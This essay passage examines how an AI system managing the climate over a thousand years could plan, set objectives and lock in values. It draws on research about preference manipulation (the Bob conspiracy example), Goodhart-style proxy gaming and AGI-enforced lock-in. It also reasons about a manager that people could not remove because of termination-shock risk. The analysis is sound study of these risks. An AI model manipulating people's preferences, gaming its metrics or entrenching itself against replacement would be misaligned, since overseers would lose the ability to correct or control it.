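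Feedback can also make errors larger. If the particles were more than twice as effective as the model predicted, each correction would overshoot by more than the original error, and the temperature swings would keep growing. Cautious engineers therefore correct only part of an error at a time. The example also assumes that the manager can measure the cooling accurately within a year, which natural variability makes difficult.

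Feedback also corrects only the variables the controller tracks. Dubey and colleagues note that, in earlier simulations, controlling the three temperature measures did not restore rainfall until researchers made rainfall a target as well.

The most serious limit is the delay before an action's effects can be observed. An AI manager can use feedback to manage aerosols, which act within months, but feedback from ice sheets comes too late. For slow systems, it needs a model that can predict damage before anyone can observe it.

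Model predictive control combines the two approaches. The controller plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. The controller still needs a good long-range model if the first step has effects it cannot undo.

### How small errors grow

Whether a small error matters after a thousand years depends on how the system treats past errors. A simple rule captures the main possibilities:

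next error = a × present error + b

Here b is the new error the model adds at each step, and a is the factor by which the existing error shrinks or grows. In the table, the initial error is zero and b is 0.001°C.

| Value of a | Behaviour of the system | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Returns towards a balance | 0.007°C | 0.01°C | 0.01°C |
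| 1 | Accumulates every error | 0.01°C | 0.1°C | 1°C |
| 1.1 | Amplifies every error | 0.016°C | Useless forecast | Useless forecast |

When a is 1.1, the formula gives an error of 138°C after 100 steps. In a real climate, the error would stop growing once it matched the natural range of the weather, but the forecast would be worthless by then. Over a few centuries, slow stores such as ice sheets and the deep ocean behave more like the middle row. For example, a slight bias in the yearly melt rate adds up to a large error in sea level.

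Errors in probabilities accumulate too. If the true risk of an environmental collapse is 0.1% a year and the model's estimate is 0.2%, the true chance of avoiding collapse for a decade is 99% and the model's estimate is 98%. Over a thousand years, the true chance is 37% and the estimate is 14%.

That difference can reverse a decision. In the earlier tipping-element example without recovery, doubling the estimated risk from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the horizon at which caution becomes optimal from about 1,000 years to about 500. A manager with a 700-year horizon would choose caution based on the mistaken 0.2% estimate, even though taking the risk is optimal at the true 0.1%. A century of observation would barely help to correct the estimate, since the chance of seeing no collapse in that time is 90% under the lower risk and 82% under the higher one.

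### When a shorter plan does better

*POMRL* recommended planning with a shorter horizon when data are scarce. The idea goes back to Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), who described planning too far ahead with limited data as a form of overfitting in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. With a longer horizon, more policies could be optimal, so the planner is more likely to choose one that looks best only because of errors in the model.

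In an invented example, project A brings a benefit of 10 within a decade, which the model predicts accurately. Project B brings a benefit of 5 after a century, but the model's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 30. A long-range planner compares the two estimates and wrongly chooses B about 43% of the time. A planner that ignores everything after the first decade always correctly chooses A.

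If project B were actually worth 40, the long-range planner would correctly choose it about 84% of the time, while the short-range planner would always choose wrongly. Shortening the planning horizon therefore helps when the distant stakes are small compared with the model's error, but it works poorly when the stakes are tens of metres of sea-level rise.

In a partial test from the aerosol research, Dubey and colleagues tried planning windows of 4, 8, 14 and 28 days, and the eight-day window gave the best overall result. The 28-day window did nearly as well on temperature but worse on rainfall, evaporation and humidity. The team also checked the calculated gradients by changing each control and running the model again. The correlation between the calculated gradients and the rerun results was 0.91 over 7 days but only 0.49 over 28.

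A chain of eight-day plans could control the climate for two years because land temperature responds to the nearby ocean within weeks. The same method would never protect an ice sheet, since eight days of melting barely changes any plan's score.

### Why climate is more predictable than weather

The gradients failed at 28 days because weather is chaotic: tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they produce completely different weather. Dubey and colleagues put the characteristic time of this growth in the middle latitudes at about a week, so a small error becomes roughly 2.7 times as large in one week and 55 times as large in four. Better models and instruments can delay the failure of a forecast, but not by centuries.

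Long-term averages are easier to predict than daily weather. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day in July ten years from now, yet July will almost certainly be warmer than January because the city receives more sunlight. Sunlight is a forcing, meaning an outside influence on the planet's energy balance. Greenhouse gases and reflective particles are also forcings, and they shift average weather much as the seasons do. An AI manager planning for the year 3000 would need to predict how forcings change these averages, but could treat daily weather as random.

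The forced response is still uncertain for reasons other than chaos. The two 10,000-year sea-level studies, for example, used models with different sensitivities to carbon dioxide. Running either model a thousand times would average out the weather but would not correct an error in its sensitivity.

Near a threshold, the two kinds of uncertainty combine. In the simulations by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, random shocks determined when the ecosystem collapsed in each run, so a good model could estimate the risk of collapse but not predict its date.

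### How far AI climate emulators can run

An emulator is an AI model that learns to imitate the climate from observations or from a slower physical model. Because it runs much faster than a physical model, an AI manager could use it to practice far more and compare many more plans. But an emulator predicts in short steps, using each prediction as the input for the next, so errors can build up.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports that many AI weather models excel for 15 days or so but become unstable when run for much longer. Recent climate emulators, which usually work on a coarser grid, are far more stable. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025), all the generative emulators tested on a simplified climate model called PlaSim remained stable for a simulated century, or 146,095 six-hour steps.

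A century is well short of a thousand years, and stability is also a weak test. An emulator that always produced today's average climate would be stable forever but predict no change. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates stability from robustness, the ability to cope with conditions unlike the training data. It argues that researchers have made good progress on stability but understand robustness poorly. This is a particular problem for climate work because the future will differ from the training data by definition. Pérez-Ortiz similarly complains that AI methods in general often assume stable conditions.

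Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose using the seasons as an easy test of how well a model will cope with a changed climate. They trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict rainfall, using data from the cooler part of the year, and tested them on the warmer part. They also trained the same designs on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested them on data from 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the designs that coped better with an unfamiliar season also tended to cope better with the later climate.

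Leading hybrid emulators, which combine physical equations with learned components, did significantly worse in unfamiliar seasons. Dividing an emulator into physically meaningful parts made it considerably more robust, though it did somewhat worse in familiar conditions. The link between seasons and climate change is based on a shift of about 40 years, so it may not hold for a much hotter world.

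*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes how an ocean emulator performed in a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but did poorly on interactions in the ocean's interior. This is a serious weakness for a long-range planner because the deep ocean stores heat for centuries. Lower error on the usual measures did not guarantee better results in this test. The test was also fairly undemanding, since it did not require values far outside the training data.

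In a harsher experiment with a 4°C warmer ocean, Dubey and colleagues found that land warmed by 3.8°C in their physics-based model, 3.9°C in the hybrid emulator NeuralGCM, and only 1.8°C in LUCIE, which learns entirely from data. NeuralGCM had the more realistic response but became unstable after about 14 months, whereas LUCIE completed a five-year run. An AI manager that chose its emulator for stability alone would therefore have used LUCIE and expected about half the land warming that the physics-based model produced.

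The cooling strategy transferred better than these differences suggest. The team applied the settings learned in the physics-based model, unchanged, to both emulators. In all three models, the strategy restored the patterns of temperature and rainfall better than simply cooling every band by 4°C. This is encouraging, though each replay lasted only a year. Dubey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same aerosol objectives produced substantially different strategies in two versions of one climate model. A plan deserves more trust if it works in several models rather than just one, unless those models share the same mistake.

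### Long tasks and long foresight

General-purpose AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

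This horizon measures how much work an agent can do, not how far ahead it can predict. The system that Strnad and colleagues trained handled 500 simulated years after an hour or two of training on a laptop, but it could do nothing outside its small model. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might write and run a climate simulation that covers 10,000 years, but no one could judge from its programming skill whether the simulation had the right melting rate for Antarctica.

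Longer task horizons could still improve planning indirectly if agents helped scientists to find errors in their models or to run more comparisons.

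## Specifying objectives that hold across generations

Even an AI manager with a perfect model of the Earth would need an objective. People write that objective in the circumstances of their own time, and the manager may still be acting on it centuries after they have died.

### One target from 2030 to 3000

Suppose that in 2030 governments tell an AI manager to hold the global average temperature at 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level until the year 3000. This target would cause trouble even if the manager met it.

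By 2100, average surface temperature may no longer show how well people are doing. In 2030 it is a reasonable stand-in for the state of harvests, coasts and coral reefs and for the risk of dangerous heat, because all of these get worse as carbon dioxide warms the planet. But the AI could later meet its temperature target with reflective particles while CO2 keeps rising. The temperature would then not show the harm to corals from more acidic water, or the sea-level rise from a deep ocean that keeps warming.

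The target also has to serve regions whose people want different climates. Suppose that one billion people in cool countries would be best off with 2°C of global warming, three billion in hot countries would be best off with 1°C, and each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. The best target, which minimizes the total loss, is then 1.25°C. If births and migration later leave two billion people in each group, the best target rises to 1.5°C, even though the physics and each group's ideal are the same.

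By 2400, people and ecosystems may have adapted to a climate that the target was meant to prevent. If a long war interrupted the cooling, the planet might spend 150 years at 2.5°C. Forests would spread towards the poles, and farmers would switch crops. Once the manager regained control, its objective would require it to cool the planet by 1°C, and doing so quickly would disrupt the lives people had rebuilt around the warmer climate.

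People may also want different things by the year 3000. In 1281 Edward I of England ordered a huntsman to kill every wolf in several western counties, but some conservationists now want to bring wolves back to Britain. An AI that had managed English wildlife on the king's instructions since then would still be killing wolves.

### When a measure stops serving its purpose

Temperature is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. As long as nobody controls temperature directly, it rises together with the damage from CO2. A manager that controls temperature with particles breaks that link, so a good reading no longer implies that the damage has stopped.

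A proxy can also fail because people respond to the improvement. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers et al., 2025) warns about the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and total consumption rises. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* gives delivery services as an example. If better logistics cut the emissions from each delivery by 20% but deliveries increased by 50%, total emissions would rise by 20%, yet a manager that scored itself on emissions per delivery would record a success.

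A manager that tracked rainfall, sea level and ocean acidity as well as temperature would miss less of the damage. But people in 2030 can list only the things they already know they value and can measure, and the gaps in that list matter more over a thousand years.

### Shifting baselines

One alternative is to ask each generation whether the environment is in good condition, but the standard for "good" can change between generations. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks it first encountered as normal and measured later losses from there. He called this a shifting baseline.

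Interviews with fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California show how quickly knowledge of past conditions can fade between generations. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same communities could remember them.

Small losses that each generation accepts can add up to a loss that none of them would have agreed to. If every generation tolerates a 10% decline in wildlife from the level it grew up with, 35% of the original wildlife remains after ten generations and about 1.5% after forty.

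An AI manager could keep accurate records for much longer than people remember, but it would lose this advantage if it learned its objective from people's approval, because it would also learn their shifted baseline. But anyone who fixes the baseline at a particular year has to justify the choice of year. The oceans in 2030 are already depleted, and restoring them to their state in 1500 might leave too little fish for ten billion people to eat.

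### People who do not exist yet

Nobody can ask the people of 2500 what they want. A manager could reasonably start by assuming that they will need food, clean water and safety, as people always have, but that doesn't settle whether they would trade a coral reef for cheaper energy.

Future generations' preferences will depend on what earlier generations leave them. People who have never seen a living reef may not miss reefs. If the manager aims to satisfy whatever preferences people turn out to have, it can let reefs die and still score well.

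In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a difficulty now known as the non-identity problem. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. A large environmental policy changes where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

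Suppose governments use up resources instead of conserving them, and people in 2300 lead poorer lives that are still worth living. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, because they would never have been born under conservation. If an AI manager's objective were to avoid making any individual worse off than they would otherwise have been, that objective would give it almost no reason to avoid ruining the distant future.

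Parfit thought the choice was still wrong, and that the reason could not be harm to particular people. If the same number of people will live under either policy, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if they are different people. A manager can apply this rule by comparing the welfare of the people who would live under each policy.

Comparing futures becomes much harder when they contain different numbers of people, and a manager that affects food and land would affect how many people are born. Ten billion people with a welfare of 8 each have a total of 80 billion. A hundred billion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 100 billion, so an optimiser that maximises the total would choose a crowded world of lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. An optimiser that maximises the average avoids it but would choose one million people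 at 9 over ten billion at 8.

Some philosophers argue that every person has a right to a decent environment, whoever they turn out to be. A policy can violate that right even if the same policy caused the person to exist. An AI manager that followed this view would guarantee everyone a minimum standard of environment instead of maximising total welfare.

### Preferences that the manager can change

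An AI manager might also change what people want while it is serving them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. The ordinary version scores every action with one reward function. The paper adds a set of possible states of mind, θ, each with its own reward function, R_θ. A state of mind includes anything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action affects the probabilities of both the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind.

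In their main example, an AI system decides in each round whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In the next round, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him the theories and has his original outlook if it did nothing. The table shows how he would score each action.

| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original outlook | 10 | −100 |
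| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there are ten rounds and Bob starts with his original outlook. If the AI does nothing, he scores each round at 10, for a total of 100. If it shows him conspiracy theories every round, he scores the first at −100 and the other nine at 100, for a total of 800. An optimiser that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at the time will therefore convert him, although he would have objected strongly at the start. Converting him produces a higher total than doing nothing only if there are at least three rounds. With two, the totals would be 0 for converting him and 20 for doing nothing.

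No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, so someone has to decide which of his preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

### Eight ways of choosing whose preferences count

The paper compares eight ways of making this decision. The middle column applies each to Bob when he starts with his original outlook.

| Preferences that count | What the AI does | Main flaw |
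|---|---|---|
| Those he has in each round | Converts him if there are at least three rounds | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even with a single round | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Does not value improvement beyond that course |
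| Those he has in each round, with a ban on altering how they develop | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any useful action |
| Those he has now, looking one round ahead | Leaves him alone | Ignores delayed harm |
| One set that the designers privilege | Depends on the set | Designers have to know which set is right |
| All the sets he could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

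An AI that counts only people's initial preferences can still have a reason to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Five of the eight rules leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents now but would welcome once she had more energy. They give Diana the same scores as Bob, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. It cannot both protect Bob and help Diana.

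The team proposes a veto rule that allows a plan only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences a person could come to have. The rule also rejects a passing plan if another passing plan is better under at least one set of preferences and no worse under the others. Education might pass this test if both the uneducated and the educated version of a person would approve of it.

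These are mathematical examples using scores the team chose, not measurements of real people. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

### Longer horizons and whole societies

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to a society whose preferences change. For an AI manager, the initial preferences could be those of people in 2030 and the final preferences those of people in 3000.

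A long planning horizon makes this problem worse. The team considers a simple class of problems with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a sufficiently long horizon always gives an AI that adds up people's current scores a reason to change their preferences.

Suppose people dislike the whiter sky that reflective particles cause. A campaign to make them stop minding would cause 100 units of annoyance today and raise their satisfaction by one unit in every later year. A manager that discounts the future would run the campaign only if its effective horizon were longer than about 101 years. In the earlier tipping-element model, the manager needed a horizon of about 1,000 years to guard against a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse. A manager with that horizon would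 also be patient enough to run the campaign.

Shortening the horizon does not always solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention now but makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, but would avoid it if it planned further ahead.

Several of the eight rules also compare the AI's plan with doing nothing, and it's hard to say what doing nothing means for a planet. If the manager has been cooling the Earth for a century, doing nothing would cause a termination shock. Nearly any plan would be better than that for everyone, so the veto rule, which was too strict for Bob, would allow almost anything. But if doing nothing would be harmless, the rule might block every proposal, because each could conflict with some preference that people might hold over forty generations.

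### Fixed environmental limits

The proposals for a lasting objective are easier to compare when applied to a single decision. Suppose that in 2400 the manager still holds warming at 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. Most people live in places where an extra half degree would be pleasant, and 70% vote to allow it. The extra warmth would melt more of Antarctica over the following millennia.

If an AI manager had a fixed limit of 1.5°C of warming, it would refuse any plan that exceeded it. The best-known environmental limits are the planetary boundaries, nine estimates of how far people can safely alter things such as the climate, fresh water and the variety of life. Gaffney and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment in which people had already crossed six of them.

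Fixed limits have advantages when a plan spans a thousand years. A written number does not change as people forget what the environment used to be like. A manager also cannot meet the limit by changing what people want. The limit protects whoever is born, which avoids the non-identity problem.

The main objection to fixed limits is that science alone cannot set them. Scientists can estimate where an ice sheet becomes unstable, but people have to decide how much risk of passing that point they will accept. Whoever fixes a number makes that decision for everyone who comes later, including people with better evidence. Limits also leave open how to share what remains within them, and they can conflict. For example, the planetary boundaries include one for particles in the atmosphere, so a manager might be able to hold the temperature limit only by moving closer to the particle limit.

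### Weighing several moral views

Philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed handling moral disagreement by weighting each moral view by the probability that it is right. For each view, the manager would multiply that probability by how good or bad an action is on that view, then add up the results.

In the 2400 case, suppose the manager assigns 60% probability to the view that only living people count, under which the extra warmth is worth +10. It assigns 40% to the view that all generations count equally, under which the warmth is worth −50. The probability-weighted total is 6 − 20 = −14, so the manager refuses.

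The two views have no common unit, and nobody has found an agreed rate for converting between them. If 50 points on the second view were worth only 10 on the first, the total would be 6 − 4 = +2, and the manager would allow the warming.

An improbable view can also dominate the decision if it assigns enormous stakes. If a third view had a probability of only 0.1% but gave the warming a score of −100,000, it would contribute −100 and outweigh the other two. Over a thousand years, views that count every possible future person easily reach such numbers. One fix is to give each view votes in proportion to its probability, as in a parliament. A very improbable view then cannot determine the decision alone, but the votes no longer reflect how much is at stake.

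Despite these problems, the approach is better than relying entirely on one theory. Someone still has to choose the probabilities, and a manager would need a legitimate way to update them as moral arguments improved.

### What people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without giving him what he wants.

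The proposal is meant to avoid the weakness of any short list of principles. People care about hundreds of things, and an optimiser would sacrifice whatever the list left out. Yudkowsky also wanted to allow for moral growth, because slavery once seemed normal to many people and some present practices may look just as bad to future generations.

Three quantities limit what the AI may do. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to people as they are now. As any of these increases, it should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. The AI would need strong agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future, but much less agreement to prevent something that people would regret.

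In the 2400 case, the manager would ask whether voters would still want the extra warmth if they fully understood the loss of ice and had thought about the people it would affect. If most would regret it, the manager should refuse. If the answer depended on choices humanity had not yet made, it should keep both options open. But the essay starts from the wishes of people alive when the AI is built. Later generations have no vote of their own, and count because those people would care about them.

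LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main objections to the proposal, that it would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values might not converge. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be extremely hard with ordinary programming, and intended a generally intelligent AI to learn how to do the extrapolation. He answered the second objection by proposing that the AI call a programmer or shut down if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. That safeguard would be dangerous in an AI running a cooling programme, because the programme has to continue.

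Checking the answer is even harder. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the ideal state of mind, so nobody could confirm what a person in that state would say. Yudkowsky himself warned against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He thought different precautions apply to AI, but the 70% who lost their vote in 2400 might well make Fred's complaint about the manager.

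### Learning from nine centuries of text

A more practical approach is to study how values have changed in the past. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built tools for this from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They further trained two sizes of an existing language model on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of those centuries. They then used 5,104 questions to score each model's values on 19 dimensions.

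The researchers then set three tests for methods of aligning an AI with human values:

- **Follow:** the AI must keep up with values as they change from century to century.
- **Predict:** the AI must come close to the values of later centuries, having seen only the earlier ones.
- **Coevolve:** the AI's answers also influence the model that stands in for people, and the score depends on how well that model keeps pace with actual history.

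Some methods realigned the AI with each century's preferences. Others extended the trend in those preferences and aligned the AI with the forecast. On the prediction test, a method that made no forecast scored highest, at 31.7, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. On the coevolution test, a forecasting method led by 39.0 to 38.6. Some of the other forecasting runs damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

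The evidence about past values is thin too. By the paper's figures, more than 99.9% of the documents are in English, and over two-thirds of the text comes from legal documents. The team also found that the models could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Even with perfect models, nine centuries would provide only nine data points, one per century, from which to forecast the next ten centuries.

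The team avoids assuming which direction counts as moral progress, but its prediction and coevolution tests give higher scores to methods that come closer to the values of later centuries. A method could therefore score well by anticipating a change for the worse. Shifting baselines are one example. If each century has accepted a warmer planet and less wildlife than the one before, the trend is towards accepting still more loss. In 2400, a manager that extended this trend would side with the 70%, and might allow more warming than they had asked for.

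### The Earth alignment principle

Gaffney and colleagues propose a broader principle, Earth alignment, under which people should develop, deploy and use AI in ways that promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind. Strong Earth alignment has three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it. People should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without concentrations of power. And AI should support social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

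The principle was written to guide governments, companies and investors, not as a reward function. The article recommends that governments consider classing an AI system as high or unacceptable risk if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system, and that companies report on AI's effects on society as well as its energy use. It is a short opinion piece, so it does not test whether the principle works.

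In the 2400 case, the first criterion counts against the extra warmth if it crosses a planetary boundary. The third is useful because it requires that voters have reliable information about the ice, which would limit a manager's freedom to shape their preferences by deceiving them. But designers should not turn trust into a score for the manager to maximise, since the manager could then raise the score by persuading people to trust it whether or not they should.

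The second criterion may rule out the whole arrangement. Giving one AI system authority over the planet's temperature would be an extreme concentration of power, even if its objective fully met the other two criteria.

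## How an AI manager could lock in one generation's values

A flawed objective would do limited harm if each generation could correct it, but much more if one generation's choice settled how the planet was run for the next thousand years. Researchers call the second outcome lock-in.

### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, leaving far fewer outcomes with a real chance. In value lock-in, that feature is the set of values that powerful actors hold. Many values could have won before the event, but afterwards all the powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

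The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more strictly, for something that has become almost impossible to change. Suppose that in 2030 five temperature targets are equally likely to be in force in the year 3000. Governments then give an AI manager one of them and agree to change it only by unanimous vote, which raises its chance of being in force that year to 95%. This is lock-in under the first definition, because the other four targets have become very unlikely. It may not be lock-in under Ord's, because the governments could still change the target in any year by unanimous vote.

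Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, gives a reason to prefer the looser definition. Rulers who could change course but never want to can fix the future as firmly as rulers who are unable to. A society might also keep changing within a narrow range, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The looser definition has no clear boundary, though, because nobody has said how far uncertainty must fall. MacAskill therefore treats lock-in as a strong case of path dependence, in which early events shape what happens much later.

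### How values could outlast the people who hold them

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

Such an institution would first have to record its goals in enough detail. A written constitution leaves gaps, and later judges fill them according to their own values. An AI that understood the founders' values could instead answer new questions as the founders would have. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, to rule on each case.

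The record would then have to survive. When the economist Philip Trammell asked a question about *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy that would take. He started from an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 per 100 billion bits per day. In his scheme, a computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. A bit then changes permanently only if most of its copies fail on the same day.

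The table applies his method to a petabyte (a million gigabytes). He worked out the billion-year case, and the thousand-year column uses the same error rate.

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors after 1,000 years | Expected errors after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 44 billion | Too many to recover the data |
| 3 | About 2 | About 2 million |
| 5 | Practically none | 0.0001 |

Finnveden also allowed for accidents that destroy a whole store, such as an earthquake. He assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% daily chance of losing its data, and that any lost store would be replaced within a day. There would then be about a 99.96% chance that at least one site held the data at all times for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would need 25 times the original storage. The estimate assumes that accidents at different sites are independent, and that a working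 civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware.

Computers also make errors while they calculate. Finnveden and colleagues cite results showing that a calculation that takes w operations on reliable parts takes roughly w log w on unreliable ones. For a trillion operations, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40, so reliability would multiply the work by about 40, up to a constant factor that depends on the design. That is a lot of extra computation, but not a prohibitive amount for an institution's most important decisions.

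Human institutions depend on each new generation of officials to carry out their goals, and those officials grew up in a different world from the founders. AGI systems could do all of an institution's work, so it would never have to hand its goals to human successors.

### What ended earlier regimes

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues review what has destabilised societies in the past and argue that AGI could remove many of those causes.

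| Past source of change | What AGI might alter |
|---|---|
| Attack from outside | A dominant institution would have no rival of similar strength |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for threats |
| A ruler's death | An AI system does not age, and backups can replace lost copies |
| New generations with other values | The same AI could stay in charge, or people might stop ageing |
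| New technology | Upheavals would become rare once people had made most discoveries |

They expect the necessary surveillance to require few resources, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or leaving to settle space. Natural disasters rarely threaten a whole civilisation. The main danger is that dust would block sunlight for a few years, which an institution could survive with other sources of energy. The remaining threats are alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, but neither matters much to a plan for the year 3000.

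Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not claim that anyone is likely to build one. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and that most people might reach similar values after enough thought. They also assume that people have learned to align AGI, meaning to make it pursue the goals they intend. The philosopher Michael Plant saw a tension between this assumption and the common fear that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that even pessimists usually think people could solve alignment with enough time, and that the paper does not address whether they will.

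The authors are least sure about drift, in which an AI's behaviour gradually departs from its goals as it learns. A perfect copy of those goals is no help if this happens. People seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and if AGI does the same, new experience could shift its values.

### Why people might be unable to remove a climate manager

None of these writers discusses an AI that manages a planet's environment, so what follows is inference. A manager that ran an aerosol cooling programme might need much less surveillance to stay in power than the institution they imagine, because even people who hated the manager's objective would have a reason to keep the programme running if stopping it risked termination shock.

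Suppose half the world's governments want to replace an AI manager that is offsetting 2°C of warming. If a replacement has a 5% chance of failing and letting the warming return, the governments may decide every year that the risk is too high. They might be right in any one year, but the same reasoning would apply the next year, so the manager could stay for centuries without anyone having chosen to keep it that long.

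Preserving values for 1,000 years is also much easier than for the millions of years in the original argument. For example, storing five copies of each bit would be more than enough. The values could be as simple as one temperature target, which a system far short of AGI could pursue.

MacAskill describes how several countries could create such an arrangement on purpose. Two governments might sign a treaty and put AI systems that both have inspected in charge of enforcing it. He thinks they could in principle verify the systems' goals if researchers learned to read them from an AI's internal workings. A climate treaty would be an obvious candidate, because governments have often failed to keep their promises on emissions.

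### Seven ways for early choices to persist

The Forethought essay covers much more than AI institutions. It replies to the view that, apart from human extinction, the effects of present actions will wash out over the very long run. MacAskill describes four technologies that would give people more control over the future:

- **AGI-based institutions** could enforce a constitution indefinitely.
- **Immortality** would let the same people, or digital copies of them, keep power.
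- **Designed beings** could have whatever preferences their makers chose, so a dictator would not need to watch citizens who could never want to rebel.
- **Self-modification** would let people fix their own beliefs, so that a zealot could become unable to doubt.

Death has often undone rulers' plans. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later. A ruler who did not die could have prevented that reversal.

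Disruption would also decrease if technology advanced so far that few surprises remained, if power became concentrated in one country or group, or if defence became so much easier than attack that whoever held territory could keep it. MacAskill thinks this last change could happen if people settle other star systems.

He writes that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, and that advanced technology could predict and manage nearly all such risks. An AI that managed planetary systems well would therefore protect whoever was in power when it started, good or bad, from one kind of shock that used to bring down governments.

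MacAskill also argues that a ruler does not need permanent control at the start. A world government might be secure for 10 years and use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such periods add up to 1,270 years. If each has a 10% chance of failure, the government has only a 48% chance of surviving all seven, and that chance falls towards zero as more periods follow. If the chance of failure halves each time, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The idea therefore requires each period of control to be much more reliable than the last, through practice, as well as longer.

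His overall estimate is more modest than these scenarios suggest. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Because variance is based on squared distances from the average, the typical distance would shrink by about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The one-third figure is his own judgement and isn't based on a model.

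### Objections to permanent control

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of the argument, which MacAskill made in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but it changes and "rots", which means it stops working well as the things around it change. An AI manager would need new code for every new satellite, aircraft or type of particle, and each update could alter how it behaves.

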